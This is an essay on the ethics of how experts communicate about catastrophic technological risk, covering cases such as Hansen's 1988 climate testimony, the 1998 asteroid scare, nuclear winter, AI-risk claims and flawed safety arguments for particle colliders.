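# The ethics of expert communication about catastrophic technological risk

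## What expert communication is and where its ethical problems come from

The ethics of expert communication about catastrophic technological risk concerns what specialists owe other people once they learn or come to believe that a technology could cause very many deaths or lasting damage to civilisation. Physicists faced this question before the first nuclear test in 1945, and researchers who build advanced artificial intelligence face it now. The ethical problems arise because the expert knows more than others about a possible catastrophe, the evidence is incomplete, and other people will act on what the expert tells them, though most cannot check it. Overstating the risk may lead a government to act against a danger that does not exist, and understating it may leave people unprotected. Experts who say nothing can also mislead people, who tend to take silence as reassurance.

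In *The ethics of expert communication* (2023), the philosopher Hugh Desmond says that a scientist engages in expert communication when three conditions hold: the audience takes the message as authoritative because of the scientist's standing, the message conveys a claim about the state of the science, and its form readily informs a decision. This excludes conference talks, which address peers, and lectures whose main aim is understanding. It also excludes commands, such as "drink no more than fourteen units", even when a scientist gives them. "Fourteen units of alcohol a week is the most you can drink without endangering your long-term health" does qualify, because it reports a finding and leaves the listener free to use it. Desmond leaves open whether the speaker deserves the authority, and a self-appointed expert whom people believe has the same power to mislead them.

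### Usable or transparent

Expert communication always involves framing, which means choosing which facts to emphasize and which to leave in the background. Even a scientist who read aloud every article on a subject would have to decide which articles were on the subject. Desmond gives the example of a virologist who selects different parts of the same science for biotech entrepreneurs, insurance actuaries and politicians. The virologist can tell the public that a virus kills 1% of those it infects, or that millions will die if nobody acts. Both statements may be true, but people who misjudge small probabilities will respond to them very differently.

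Desmond concludes from this that a message cannot be both as usable as possible and as transparent as possible, which he calls the fundamental dilemma for expert communication. The most usable message is a bare "do this!", which contains no science, while the most transparent is the whole published literature with its contradictions, which no minister could act on. Weather forecasts are near the usable end. Tomorrow's forecast draws on rival numerical models and assumed parameter values and carries a good deal of uncertainty, but the forecaster leaves out nearly all of this because listeners want to know whether to take an umbrella, and no one feels deceived. Leaving out such detail becomes a moral matter when a hurricane may be coming. Some meteorologists then favour stressing the possibility of the worst case so that people prepare, while others reply that repeated false alarms damage forecasters'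 credibility.

An expert can ease the dilemma by giving a short message first and then setting out the evidence and its gaps. But people act on the short message, and journalists repeat it, as they did after James Hansen's 1988 Senate testimony on global warming.

### Hansen's 99 per cent

On 23 June 1988 Hansen, a climate scientist who directed NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, told a US Senate committee that global warming had begun. Many people remember the phrase "99 percent confidence". In the hearing transcript, *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change*, Hansen (1988) applied that figure only to the claim that the warming of the previous thirty years was a real trend and not a chance fluctuation. Hansen (2021), in *1988*, a draft memoir chapter, explains the figure: the planet had warmed by about 0.4°C, three times the 0.13°C by which a single year typically differs from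 the average, and chance alone would produce so large a rise less than 1% of the time. (This differs from the probability that the warming was due to chance.) Hansen gave no number for the claim that greenhouse gases were the cause, only "a high degree of confidence". Hansen also acknowledged that some of the telltale signs were only beginning to emerge, that more data were needed, and that nobody could blame a specific drought on the greenhouse effect.

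Later accounts left out most of this. The Daily Herald (1988) reported that Hansen saw only a 1% chance that he was wrong to blame man-made gases, which applied his figure to the cause of the trend rather than to the trend itself. Desmond's paper on honest communication makes the same mistake thirty-five years later. The audience heard a precise figure and attached it to the claim it cared about most.

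Many of Hansen's colleagues were annoyed. The memoir quotes a 1989 report in *Science* by the journalist Richard Kerr, who had attended a workshop on the testimony. Kerr wrote that the critics objected to Hansen leaving out the qualifiers that an imprecise science calls for, though they did not think he was demonstrably wrong. One of them told Kerr that Hansen was saying things to Congress "that we are reluctant to say ourselves", and another guessed that in a secret ballot most of those present would say greenhouse warming was probably there. Hansen's defence, as Desmond reconstructs it, began with the undisputed rise in carbon dioxide from 280 parts per million in the nineteenth century to 350 in the mid-1980s. Given the known physics, Hansen found it inconceivable that this had no effect on the climate. On this view, a summary that dwelt on the missing direct proof would have described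 the science less accurately. Hansen adds that scientists are penalised immediately for "crying wolf" but not for "fiddling while Rome burns".

*The greenhouse effect is here* (2018), an article on the climate science website RealClimate, concluded thirty years later that Hansen had been right to claim that greenhouse warming had been detected. That vindicates the claim but cannot by itself vindicate the way he made it, since a lucky guess would also have proved right. The transcript is better evidence, and the testimony holds up well there because Hansen gave each claim its own degree of confidence. His later refusal to clarify a mistake in writing is harder to defend than his claim of 99 per cent confidence. He had offered a hedged speculation about why the US Southeast and Midwest should see more heat, and later conceded that this was a mistake because the model could not support it. When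 a colleague asked for a written clarification to read out at a meeting of the National Academy of Sciences, Hansen refused, partly because he feared that news of even a minor flaw would cast doubt on the rest of his testimony.

### Persuasion, manipulation and the limits of transparency rules

Codes of scientific conduct mostly treat honesty as transparency. The European code, for instance, requires scientists to be open about their assumptions and values and about how robust their evidence is, including what they do not know. Desmond accepts transparency as a value but objects that such a rule does not help experts decide what to leave out, which is the choice they actually face.

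Caveats can also be a form of framing. In 1989, before another Senate hearing, the White House budget office insisted on adding a paragraph to Hansen's written testimony, with instructions to treat the projected changes as estimates from evolving models and not as reliable predictions. The addition appeared to disclose uncertainty, as a transparency rule requires. Hansen thought his testimony already had the right caveats, and he arranged with Senator Al Gore to explain at the hearing that the budget office had written the paragraph.

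Desmond, however, allows that a scientist may legitimately downplay or ignore some studies that disagree with a consensus, so that the public does not have to interpret every stray result. In *Expertise, disagreement, and trust in vaccine science and policy*, Giubilini, Gur-Arie and Jamrozik (2023) use advice on COVID-19 vaccines to argue that experts who fail to acknowledge disagreement and uncertainty can undermine trust in themselves and in vaccination. Downplaying dissent seems safest where a consensus is old and broad. With a new technology there may be no consensus, in which case omitting disagreement misreports the state of the science.

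Desmond replaces transparency with a distinction between persuasion and manipulation, based on how a message affects the listener's agency, the capacity to decide how to pursue one's own goals. Someone who persuades wants a particular response but leaves the listener better able to choose, while someone who manipulates tries to control the choice, for example by withholding a crucial fact. If a fire breaks out during a packed rock concert, news of it might start a stampede. Organisers who ask the crowd to leave, and to trust them because there is no time to explain, are being paternalistic, but they are still persuading. If they invent a medical emergency in the band instead, they are manipulating the crowd, even if their motive is kind.

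The distinction is not always this clear. Desmond also imagines a physicist who detects a radiation leak, cannot measure its strength, and warns the neighbours that it is "highly dangerous". Desmond does not consider this manipulative, since people care about their health and the warning lets them act on that concern. That judgment is doubtful, because the physicist could add in one sentence that nobody has yet measured the leak, and a resident deciding whether to move a frail parent would want to know that.

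Desmond offers no rule for such cases. Experts have to weigh care for the audience's interests against respect for its agency, and should often put respect first, because they can seldom predict a message's consequences well enough to justify deciding for other people. Judging messages by their total consequences would sometimes justify manipulation, and duties can conflict, so Desmond relies on practical wisdom, while granting that the notion can seem frustratingly vague. Because it is vague, a scientist who shades the truth for a good cause can appeal to it as easily as one who does not.

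### Inductive risk

Experts make value judgements even before they decide how to present a finding, when they decide whether they have one. Philosophers discuss this as inductive risk, the risk of harm from wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence.

Richard Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) gives the classic argument that scientists make ethical judgements in the course of doing science, not only when they choose topics or apply results. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses, but no evidence proves a hypothesis completely, so they must judge whether the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical judgement. We should want far more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

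Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argued instead that if acceptance depends on how bad an error would be, scientists should stop accepting hypotheses, because they cannot know what others will use them for. Suppose a batch of polio vaccine has passed a sample test, and a physician wants to inoculate children with it while a vet wants to inoculate monkeys. Let *p* be the probability that the batch is clean, *B* the benefit of using a clean batch and *L* the loss from using a contaminated one. Using the batch has the better expected outcome when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*L*, that is, when *p* > *L*/(*B* + *L*). If, for illustration, the loss is 9 times the benefit for monkeys and 999 times for children, the vet needs a probability above 0.9 and the physician one above 0.999. At *p* = 0.99 the vet should use the batch and the physician should not. A scientist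 who only declares the batch clean or not clean would lead one of them to the wrong decision, but a scientist who reports the probability lets both decide correctly.

Rudner had anticipated the suggestion that scientists could avoid value judgements by reporting probabilities instead of accepting hypotheses. He argued that a scientist who reports that the probability is *p* accepts the hypothesis that it is *p*, and so still makes a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, but he considered the objection one of the strongest against his view and conceded that such difficulties might be fatal to it.

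Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), shifted the argument to the choices scientists make before they have a probability to report. Her main case is a study of dioxin, an industrial pollutant, that toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver three times and reached three different tumour counts: for the original study, for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980 and for the paper industry in 1990. The seven pathologists of 1990 settled their disagreements by majority vote. Classifying borderline slides as benign makes dioxin look safer and leads to laxer regulation, while classifying them as malignant has the opposite effect. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would not have solved the problem, because the livers of the heavily dosed rats were visibly poisoned. The final figure depends on all these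 choices, but the official who receives it cannot see them. Douglas adds that people treat scientists' claims as authoritative, so scientists share responsibility for foreseeable harm when they are wrong.

*Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, a later essay by Douglas, also takes up Rudner's regress: an estimate of uncertainty may itself be wrong, and someone must judge whether it is good enough. This is the weaker half of the case, because people can hold a degree of belief without formally accepting a statement about it, and a slightly wrong probability usually does less damage than a wrong yes or no. The argument about the slides is much harder to answer. Jeffrey's position also has less force for expert communication than for science in general, because telling a minister something is an act, and someone has to decide whether a result is firm enough to pass on, even as a probability.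 His advice still has merit wherever a defensible number exists, since people with different stakes can weigh it against their own. Douglas allows values to settle how much evidence scientists demand, but never to take the place of evidence.

### What sets catastrophic technology apart

A weather forecaster can compare thousands of past forecasts with the weather that followed. Hansen had a century of thermometer readings, and the next few decades would show whether he was right. An expert who suspects that a new technology could kill most of humanity has no such record, because the event has never happened. The expert must argue from mechanisms, models and partial analogies, and so depends much more on personal judgement. Scientists normally wait for better data before they commit themselves. That is sensible when errors can be corrected later, but if experts underestimate a risk like this,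 people may not survive to correct the mistake.

Expertise about a technology's risks is also often concentrated among the people building it. Desmond contrasts public health advice with nuclear safety advice, which rests on standard procedures and fairly precise predictions. That description fits a mature industry but not the first atomic bomb. Douglas recounts that before the 1945 test, several theoretical physicists realised that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Hans Bethe calculated that the chance was vanishingly small. Few people outside the bomb project could have thought of the danger, let alone checked the calculation. Rudner wondered what probability the project's scientists had required before they went ahead, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in those terms. Similarly, many of the people who best understand the most capable AI systems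 work for the companies that build them, and depend on those companies for their salaries and for access to the evidence.

The details can also be dangerous. To prove that a virus could become more contagious, a biologist might publish an explanation of how, but that explanation is also a method for making it more contagious. Transparency then conflicts with safety as well as usability, because the evidence that would convince a sceptic may be evidence the expert should not release.

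An expert who finds evidence that a technology could cause a catastrophe must first decide how thoroughly to check it before advising anyone, and then how to state the probability. The expert must then decide whether the public has a claim to hear about the finding, which details to withhold, and whether to tell the company that could fix the problem before telling anyone else. Governments, courts and the public need different things from the same evidence, so the expert must choose how to address each of them. Employees of AI companies must also decide what to disclose, and when, if their employer would prefer silence. If the warning turns out to be mistaken, the expert must decide how to retract it.

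## Checking a claim before advising on it

An expert who repeats a claim lends it authority, and a minister or journalist who hears it will usually assume that the expert has checked it. Often the expert has only read it somewhere. A proper check has six steps:

1. Trace the claim back to whoever first made it, through every article and report that repeated it.
2. Read that source and see whether it supports the claim in its present form.
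3. Look for someone who reached the same result independently, with different data or assumptions.
4. Ask a competent person who expects the claim to be wrong to attack it.
5. Consider whether the question falls within one's own competence, and what one stands to gain from either answer.
6. Write down what remains unchecked, and pass that on with the claim.

The first two steps need little specialist knowledge and often take no more than an afternoon. People skip them anyway, and three claims about AI spread widely as a result.

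### Three claims about AI that outran their sources

In March 2023, Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin called on world leaders in a New York Times column to respond to the dangers of AI. They wrote that half of the over 700 leading academics and researchers in a survey saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Others shortened this to the claim that half of all AI researchers see a 10% chance of extinction.

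The source was a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. About 4,300 people who had published at two machine-learning conferences were invited, and 738 replied. Only 162 of them answered the question behind the headline figure, which was about extinction or disempowerment through a human failure to control AI. A different subset gave a median answer of 5% to a broader question about extinction or disempowerment from AI advances of any kind. The broader event cannot be less likely than the narrower one, so wording or chance must explain part of the gap, as AI Impacts pointed out. In the group's larger 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The claim was therefore roughly right about researchers who answer such surveys, and a speaker who had read the source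 could have kept the figure and said whose opinion it was.

The second claim was not supported by its source. In April 2025, researchers at MIT's Sloan School of Management and Safe Security, a company that sells cybersecurity software, released a working paper on ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment. They attributed about 80% of some 2,800 attacks to groups that used AI. The number circulated for about six months before the security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the paper listed almost every major ransomware group as using AI and gave no evidence for it. MIT then took the paper down. Anyone who checked the paper for evidence could have raised the same objection in April.

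In the third case the citations existed but rested on little evidence. In 2023 the Centre for the Governance of AI published a paper arguing that the risks of openly releasing some highly capable future models, including bioterrorism, might outweigh the benefits. A critic who writes as 1a3orn followed up every reference on biological risk. Apart from statements by the AI company Anthropic, whose data outsiders could not see, the references all traced back to a single classroom exercise at MIT, in which students had asked chatbots about pandemic pathogens for an hour. Nobody had compared them with students who had only a search engine, so the exercise could not show what the chatbots added. RAND, a policy research institute, made that comparison in a study published in January 2024 and found no statistically significant difference between attack plans drawn up with and without a language model.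 That July the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded in a report on open models that the evidence did not yet settle whether restrictions were warranted.

A badly supported claim can still be true, or become true later. RAND tested models from 2023. In May 2025, Anthropic put stricter safeguards on a new model because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. That did not make the earlier citations better evidence, but an official who had dismissed the whole subject as debunked would also have made a mistake.

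### The asteroid of March 1998

Experts who produce a finding have no earlier source to trace, so other people have to check it. Brian Marsden directed the Minor Planet Center, which collects the world's asteroid observations for the International Astronomical Union. On 11 March 1998 he announced that a mile-wide asteroid, 1997 XF11, was "virtually certain" to pass closer than the Moon in October 2028, and that a collision was "not entirely out of the question". An object of that size could kill hundreds of millions of people. Newspapers around the world put the story on their front pages. A day later, *Asteroid Will Miss Earth by "Comfortable Distance" in 2028* (1998), a statement from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, put the probability of impact at zero.

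After two JPL astronomers found the asteroid overnight on photographic plates from 1990, many people concluded that this new evidence had removed the danger. The planetary scientist Clark Chapman, a severe critic of Marsden, disagrees. In *The Asteroid Impact Scare of Mid-March 1998*, Chapman (1998) writes that observations available by late December 1997 already ruled out a collision for all practical purposes. Marsden had not done the calculation that would have shown this. *1997XF11 and Its Possible Hazard to the Earth*, another account of the episode, describes his estimate of a "small" chance as largely subjective. It adds that when JPL scientists made the first formal calculation, they realised within an hour that the probability was essentially zero.

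In the Washington Post report *Asteroid Far-Miss Moves Astronomers to Rethink System*, Sawyer calls Marsden a recognised master at computing orbits from preliminary data. But finding the probability of a collision takes a further calculation, and an expert can easily fail to notice when a task requires a different skill. Colleagues might have noticed if he had asked them. Chapman says that Marsden kept new observations to himself for up to a month and consulted nobody at another institution before the announcement. Nobody else had done the calculations on the data he had already released.

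Daniel Green, Marsden's associate, defended the alert to Sawyer. He said that four independent groups had made the observations, using different software and getting similar results, and that astronomers criticised the centre whenever it held anything back. Marsden had not meant the news to travel so far so fast, but a spokesman for the American Astronomical Society persuaded him to release it on the internet. The alert also got people to search the old plates, as Marsden wanted. Chapman replies that Marsden could have asked for the plates by telephone, which seems right, given that the supposed impact was thirty years away.

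New rules followed quickly. The Los Angeles Times (1998) reported in May that NASA-funded astronomers had agreed to keep such discoveries to themselves for 48 hours while they calculated orbits, after which NASA would hold the news for another 24 hours. The International Astronomical Union's *Position Statement* (2001) set out a voluntary procedure. An astronomer who predicted an impact at least as likely as an impact from the background population of similar objects could send the data and calculations to five specialists, who would review them in confidence, normally within 72 hours. The astronomer remained free to publish regardless of what the reviewers concluded.

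This arrangement caused a different problem. In a 2006 discussion printed with Engvold (2007), in *The IAU Role*, the astronomer Alan Harris said that the committee had "backfired on us" because it evaluated possible collisions essentially in secret. Giovanni Valsecchi, a member of the team, replied that it is secrecy to withhold a confirmed result, but not to hold back one you are still checking because you do not yet trust it. The distinction is sound, but outsiders cannot tell whether the team is withholding a confirmed result or still checking one.

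A second computer system largely ended the argument. *Whom should we call?*, a later account of the data policy, describes the urgent research programme that followed the 1998 scare and led to the first automatic impact monitor in November 1999. Since 2002, one system in Pisa and another at JPL have scanned for impacts independently. Andrea Milani, who worked on the Pisa system, told the 2006 meeting that the two teams posted important cases within minutes of confirming that their results agreed. They used only public observations, and outsiders had downloaded the Pisa software and reproduced its results. The International Astronomical Union's *Working Group on Near Earth Objects*, a report on the union's work in this period, predicted little further need for the formal review because the online tools had made checking practically instantaneous.

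Asteroid astronomers could check a claim before advising on it because the observations were public and everyone accepted the same physics. Someone who doubts the results of an AI company's internal tests usually cannot rerun the tests.

### Nuclear winter

The 1983 announcement of nuclear winter is a harder case, because the five scientists behind it had sought review before they went public. The group, known by its members' initials as TTAPS, included the astronomer Carl Sagan. They had modelled how smoke from burning cities would affect the climate after a nuclear war. In their baseline case, a war of 5,000 megatons, land temperatures fell to about −20°C within a month.

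Writing in *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan (1983) began *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* from the principle that apocalyptic predictions need "higher standards of evidence" than claims with lower stakes. He reported that almost 100 scientists had attended a conference on the findings in April 1983, and that half a dozen further calculations had confirmed them. The findings were announced publicly at a conference in Washington on 31 October, and by then Sagan had also taken the warning to the popular press. The scientific paper on the findings appeared in *Science* on 23 December (Smithsonian Magazine, *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*).

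Critics objected to the order of events. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) complained that a paid publicity campaign had preceded the study's publication and circulation, and likened this to stock-market manipulation. That is unfair to a paper that had been through the April meeting and that *Science* had accepted. Still, for 53 days scientists outside the circle could hear the conclusion but not read the published case for it. Meanwhile, Sagan was arguing that the superpowers should cut their arsenals to a small percentage of their size at the time, a political conclusion he called "apparently inescapable".

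Later findings on nuclear winter have been mixed. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) recounts that critics attacked the TTAPS model for treating the atmosphere in one dimension, ignoring feedbacks and poorly representing how rain removes smoke. Several studies in the 1980s found milder cooling, though others agreed with TTAPS, and a study from the 2000s using modern tools found that a large war would lower temperatures by seven to eight degrees for years. The sharpest disagreement now concerns a smaller war between India and Pakistan. One team calculated that it would cool the Earth by up to 1.6°C. In 2018 scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory used the same scenario and climate model and found no nuclear winter. The two teams differed over how much fuel the cities contained and whether the fires would merge into firestorms, which lift smoke high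 enough to stay aloft. A third study, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, found a larger effect than Los Alamos had, but a shorter one than the first team's.

So the weak point was the first stage, the fires. Scouras and colleagues note that some studies skipped that stage and took their quantity of smoke from earlier nuclear winter papers. Such studies can test the climate model, but however many of them agree, they add no evidence about the amount of smoke. The third step of a check therefore requires different assumptions as well as different people.

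Congress asked for a new assessment in 2021. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), the resulting National Academies report, identified major uncertainties and data gaps at every stage. Its conclusion identified fires, emissions, and the effects on ecosystems and society as relatively more uncertain than the rest. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, still describes scientists as divided.

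Even so, the danger described in the 1983 warning may well be real. The TTAPS paper acknowledged large uncertainties, and the public message needed to do so just as plainly. Scouras and colleagues say interest faded partly because science was mixed with politics, but more because the Cold War ended.

### How much delay a check is worth

Marsden could have waited a day without doing any harm, but an expert who suspects that a dangerous virus has escaped from a laboratory may not have that long. How much an expert should check a claim before advising on it depends on how much harm the delay could do.

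Suppose that a finding has a 20% chance of being real. A warning averts 1,000 units of harm if it is, and a false alarm costs 50 units if it is not. Warning at once is then worth

0.2 × 1,000 − 0.8 × 50 = 160.

Now suppose that a check would catch 90% of false claims and let every true one through, but that the delay loses a fraction *d* of the benefit of warning. Checking first is worth

0.2 × 1,000 × (1 − *d*) − 0.8 × 0.1 × 50 = 200(1 − *d*) − 4.

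If the delay loses 5% of the benefit, checking first is worth 186, compared with 160 for warning at once, so the expert should check. The two options are equal when 200(1 − *d*) − 4 = 160, where *d* is the share of the benefit lost to the delay, so the break-even loss is 18%. If the loss would be greater, it is better to warn at once and say that the check is still under way.

The 18% is the 36 units of false-alarm damage that the check prevents, divided by the 200 units of harm that the warning is expected to avert. If the harm were ten times as large and a false alarm did the same damage as before, the expert could lose at most 1.8%. On these numbers, graver claims deserve shorter vetting, although people tend to feel the opposite. But a graver warning usually does more damage when it is false, because people evacuate cities or abandon an industry, and if that damage also rises tenfold,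 the limit returns to 18%.

Real checks also reject some true findings, especially when the reviewers dislike the conclusion. With a 5% delay loss, a check that rejected 14% of real dangers would be slightly worse than no check. An expert should therefore ask how often a reviewer rejects real dangers as well as how often they catch false ones.

The calculation leaves out a third option, telling a few people who can check the claim or begin to prepare before telling everyone else. Marsden could have messaged only JPL, which would have settled the matter within hours. This option works less well when the only people able to check the claim have reasons to suppress the result.

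### How low the bar should be

Jeffrey's rule for the vaccine batch also gives a probability threshold below which a warning is not worth issuing. If there is no time to check, and the benefit is the harm averted and the loss is the harm from a false alarm, the threshold here is 50/1,050, or just under 5%. If the harm averted rises to a million units, the threshold falls to about one in 20,000.

The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the bigger the possible disaster, the lower the bar for taking it seriously. He applies this principle to a *Nature* editorial that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and dismissed talk of existential risk as fearmongering. Price objects that the editors could not have had the expertise to be as certain as such a dismissal requires, especially when leading scientists in the field had raised the concern. He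 does not say that the editors were wrong about AI.

Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The day before the launch in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the rubber seals in the booster rockets, argued for hours that the cold made it too dangerous to fly. NASA officials said they were appalled. Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and seven people died. NASA's management had put the risk of catastrophic failure at one in 100,000, while the agency's engineers put it at about one in 100. For AI, Price suggests using the risk in commercial aviation, roughly one serious accident in ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

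Price concludes that the two sides of the debate carry different burdens of proof. Criminal courts demand more of the prosecution because convicting the innocent is so bad, and emergency rooms accept many false alarms so that they miss few heart attacks. Likewise, someone who wants to set aside a risk to everyone alive must show more than someone who wants to keep considering it. Price accepts that nobody can measure the probability of an AI catastrophe the way an insurer measures that of a house fire, but replies that the *Challenger* engineers had no large trials to draw on either, and a decision still had to be made.

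One worry is that a low enough bar would admit any claim. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a stranger who promises or threatens something so enormous that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify handing over your wallet. Price answers that any practical response must rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern, and that the probabilities claimed for AI risks are far from tiny anyway.

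That answer depends on where the probabilities come from. In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2025) criticizes the habit of giving a dramatic claim a 1% chance without new evidence, then relying on the size of the stakes to make it matter. He is arguing against longtermism, the view that we should give great weight to effects on the very distant future, and he does not discuss Price, but the same objection applies. Anyone can invent endless catastrophes, such as Thorstad's example of a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. These scenarios compete with one another, so most of them must have minute probabilities. The default probability for a specific, unsupported claim about the far future is therefore close to zero, and anyone who wants to assign a higher one has to argue for it.

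Richard Yetter Chappell, one of the people Thorstad criticizes, replied beneath the essay that his 1% was only meant to illustrate how expected value works, and that the carols were far less credible than the scenarios longtermists discuss. He is surely right about the carols, but in making that comparison he concedes that the discussion has to turn to evidence.

Price and Thorstad disagree less than they seem to, because different acts can require different amounts of evidence. Deciding to investigate a possible catastrophe commits few resources, and Price makes a strong argument for doing so on limited evidence. His argument also counts against experts who dismiss a risk without asking how they might be wrong. But it doesn't justify stating the danger more firmly than the evidence allows, and a government needs more evidence to ban something than to fund a study. Sagan's demand for higher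 standards of evidence suits these later stages, but would be a poor rule for deciding what to investigate.

### When the reassuring argument may be wrong

Experts check warnings more often than reassurances. Reassurances include Hans Bethe's calculation that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere and safety reports for experiments that might, in theory, destroy the planet.

In their discussion of such reports, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an argument for safety gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that the argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

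P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

The report supplies P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument holds. Suppose it is one in a billion. Suppose also that the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001,

or just over one in a million. This is a thousand times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. Refining the one in a billion to one in a trillion would change almost nothing.

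One in a thousand is probably too low an estimate of the chance that an argument has a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model in which journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and retraction catches only some errors. They distinguish failures of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's theory failed when he estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years, because physicists did not yet know about radioactivity. Calculation failed in 1999, when NASA lost a Mars probe because of a confusion between metric and imperial units. Modelling failed in 1954, when American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo bomb to yield 4 to 8 megatons and it yielded 15. The designers were among the best physicists in the world and knew what was at stake, but they had left out the reactions of one form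 of lithium. Fallout from the test killed a Japanese fisherman.

The formula applies to the safety case for a particle accelerator. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory, physicists considered whether it might create "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the Earth into more of the same. A key analysis in the safety case put the chance below two in a billion per year, partly because cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe without destroying the stars. The argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument would be about 0.3%, far larger than the risk it estimated.

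The safety argument for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider treated the Earth's survival as evidence that the collider was safe. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that this evidence is weaker than it looks, because observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. After correcting for this, they estimated the risk at below one in a trillion per year. The conclusion that the collider was safe still held, but it had already been running for five years on a flawed argument.

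The hardest number to defend is P(X|not A), because nobody knows how likely the end of the world is if a safety report is wrong. If the example had used one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the final answer would have been two in a billion, close to the report's original one in a billion. Ord and colleagues admit that the term is very difficult to estimate. They reply that a critic who wants to set it very low must justify that choice too, and that even someone who gives their method only a 10% chance of being right should revise the one in a billion to about one in ten million. The formula is more useful for exposing false precision than for producing a trustworthy estimate.

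Doubt about an argument can also lower an alarming estimate. If an argument puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50%, but has an even chance of being unsound, and you would say 1% without it, the formula gives about 25%. Doubt moves an extreme estimate towards whatever you would believe without the argument, which lowers estimates close to certainty and usually raises very small ones.

The remedy is to find more arguments that do not share a weak point. For the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, near Geneva, physicists argued that any microscopic black holes would evaporate almost at once. If some were stable enough to survive, they would probably be unable to shed their electric charge, and the Earth would have caught charged ones made by cosmic rays long ago, yet it survives. Even if both arguments failed, the continued existence of white dwarfs and neutron stars would rule out black holes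 that could consume the planet quickly. Ord and colleagues praise this layering, although they still thought the physicists' report should not be the last word. They also recommend splitting the work between a "blue" team that tries to estimate the risk objectively and a "red" team that tries to show that the danger is real, with repeated rounds of criticism between them. When the claim being checked is a warning, the red team should instead try to show that nothing is wrong.

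## Stating how likely a catastrophe is

After checking a warning as far as time allows, an expert has to tell people how likely the catastrophe is. A number alone can hide how little evidence supports it, and a vague word leaves listeners to guess the number. In *The ethics of scientific communication under uncertainty*, Keohane, Lane and Oppenheimer (2014) propose five principles for scientists: honesty, precision, relevance to the audience, transparency about the process behind the conclusion, and a statement of its uncertainty. They hold that some of these principles matter in themselves, and that scientists may trade off the ones that are only means to an end against one another. For example, an expert might round a figure to make it easier to use, but should not round it to make the danger look smaller.

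### The sea-level range of 2007

One test case comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the world's governments. IPCC (2007) projected that the sea would rise by between 0.18 and 0.59 metres by the 2090s, across six emissions scenarios. The range covered the expansion of warming seawater, the melting of glaciers, and changes in the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets. It assumed that ice already flowing faster into the sea would keep flowing at the same rate, and it left out any further speed-up from warming because no model could simulate one. A rough calculation suggested that such a speed-up could add as much as 0.17 metres, which would have raised the top of the range to about 0.76 metres. The IPCC listed the extra 0.17 metres in a separate row of its table and left it out of the total, explaining that it could not assess how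 likely the speed-up was.

The IPCC was honest, since it disclosed the omission and warned that it could not rule out larger values. It also documented its process, although readers had to work through a technical chapter to follow it. The range looked more precise than it was, because it was given to the centimetre and was narrower than the previous report's, yet described an incomplete total. The IPCC did worst at serving its audience, since an engineer choosing the height of a sea wall cares most about the upper end of the range, where the missing ice mattered. The summary for policymakers explained the uncertainty in its text but reduced it to a column heading in its table.

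Scientists disagreed about this choice at the time, as Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2023) recount in *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users*. Some thought it courageous to refuse to give a "likely" range that the science could not support. Others objected that a range that included only some ice processes would confuse people. Kopp and colleagues think some users may have planned for the partial range alone. The team behind Britain's 2009 assessment noticed the caveat and developed a high-end scenario for contingency planning. The IPCC could have helped less careful readers by adding one sentence beside the range: "Faster ice flow could add another 0.1 to 0.2 metres, or more, but nobody can yet say how likely that is."

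The episode may belong to a wider pattern. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, in *Climate change prediction* (2013), reviewed comparisons of earlier projections with later measurements and concluded that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". In 2001 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Arctic summer ice shrank faster than the models simulated, and no IPCC projection had included the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release. Overestimates were rarer, though the IPCC's first report predicted more warming than followed. Brysse and colleagues suggest that scientists prize restraint and so demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. Some may also fear that critics will call them alarmists.

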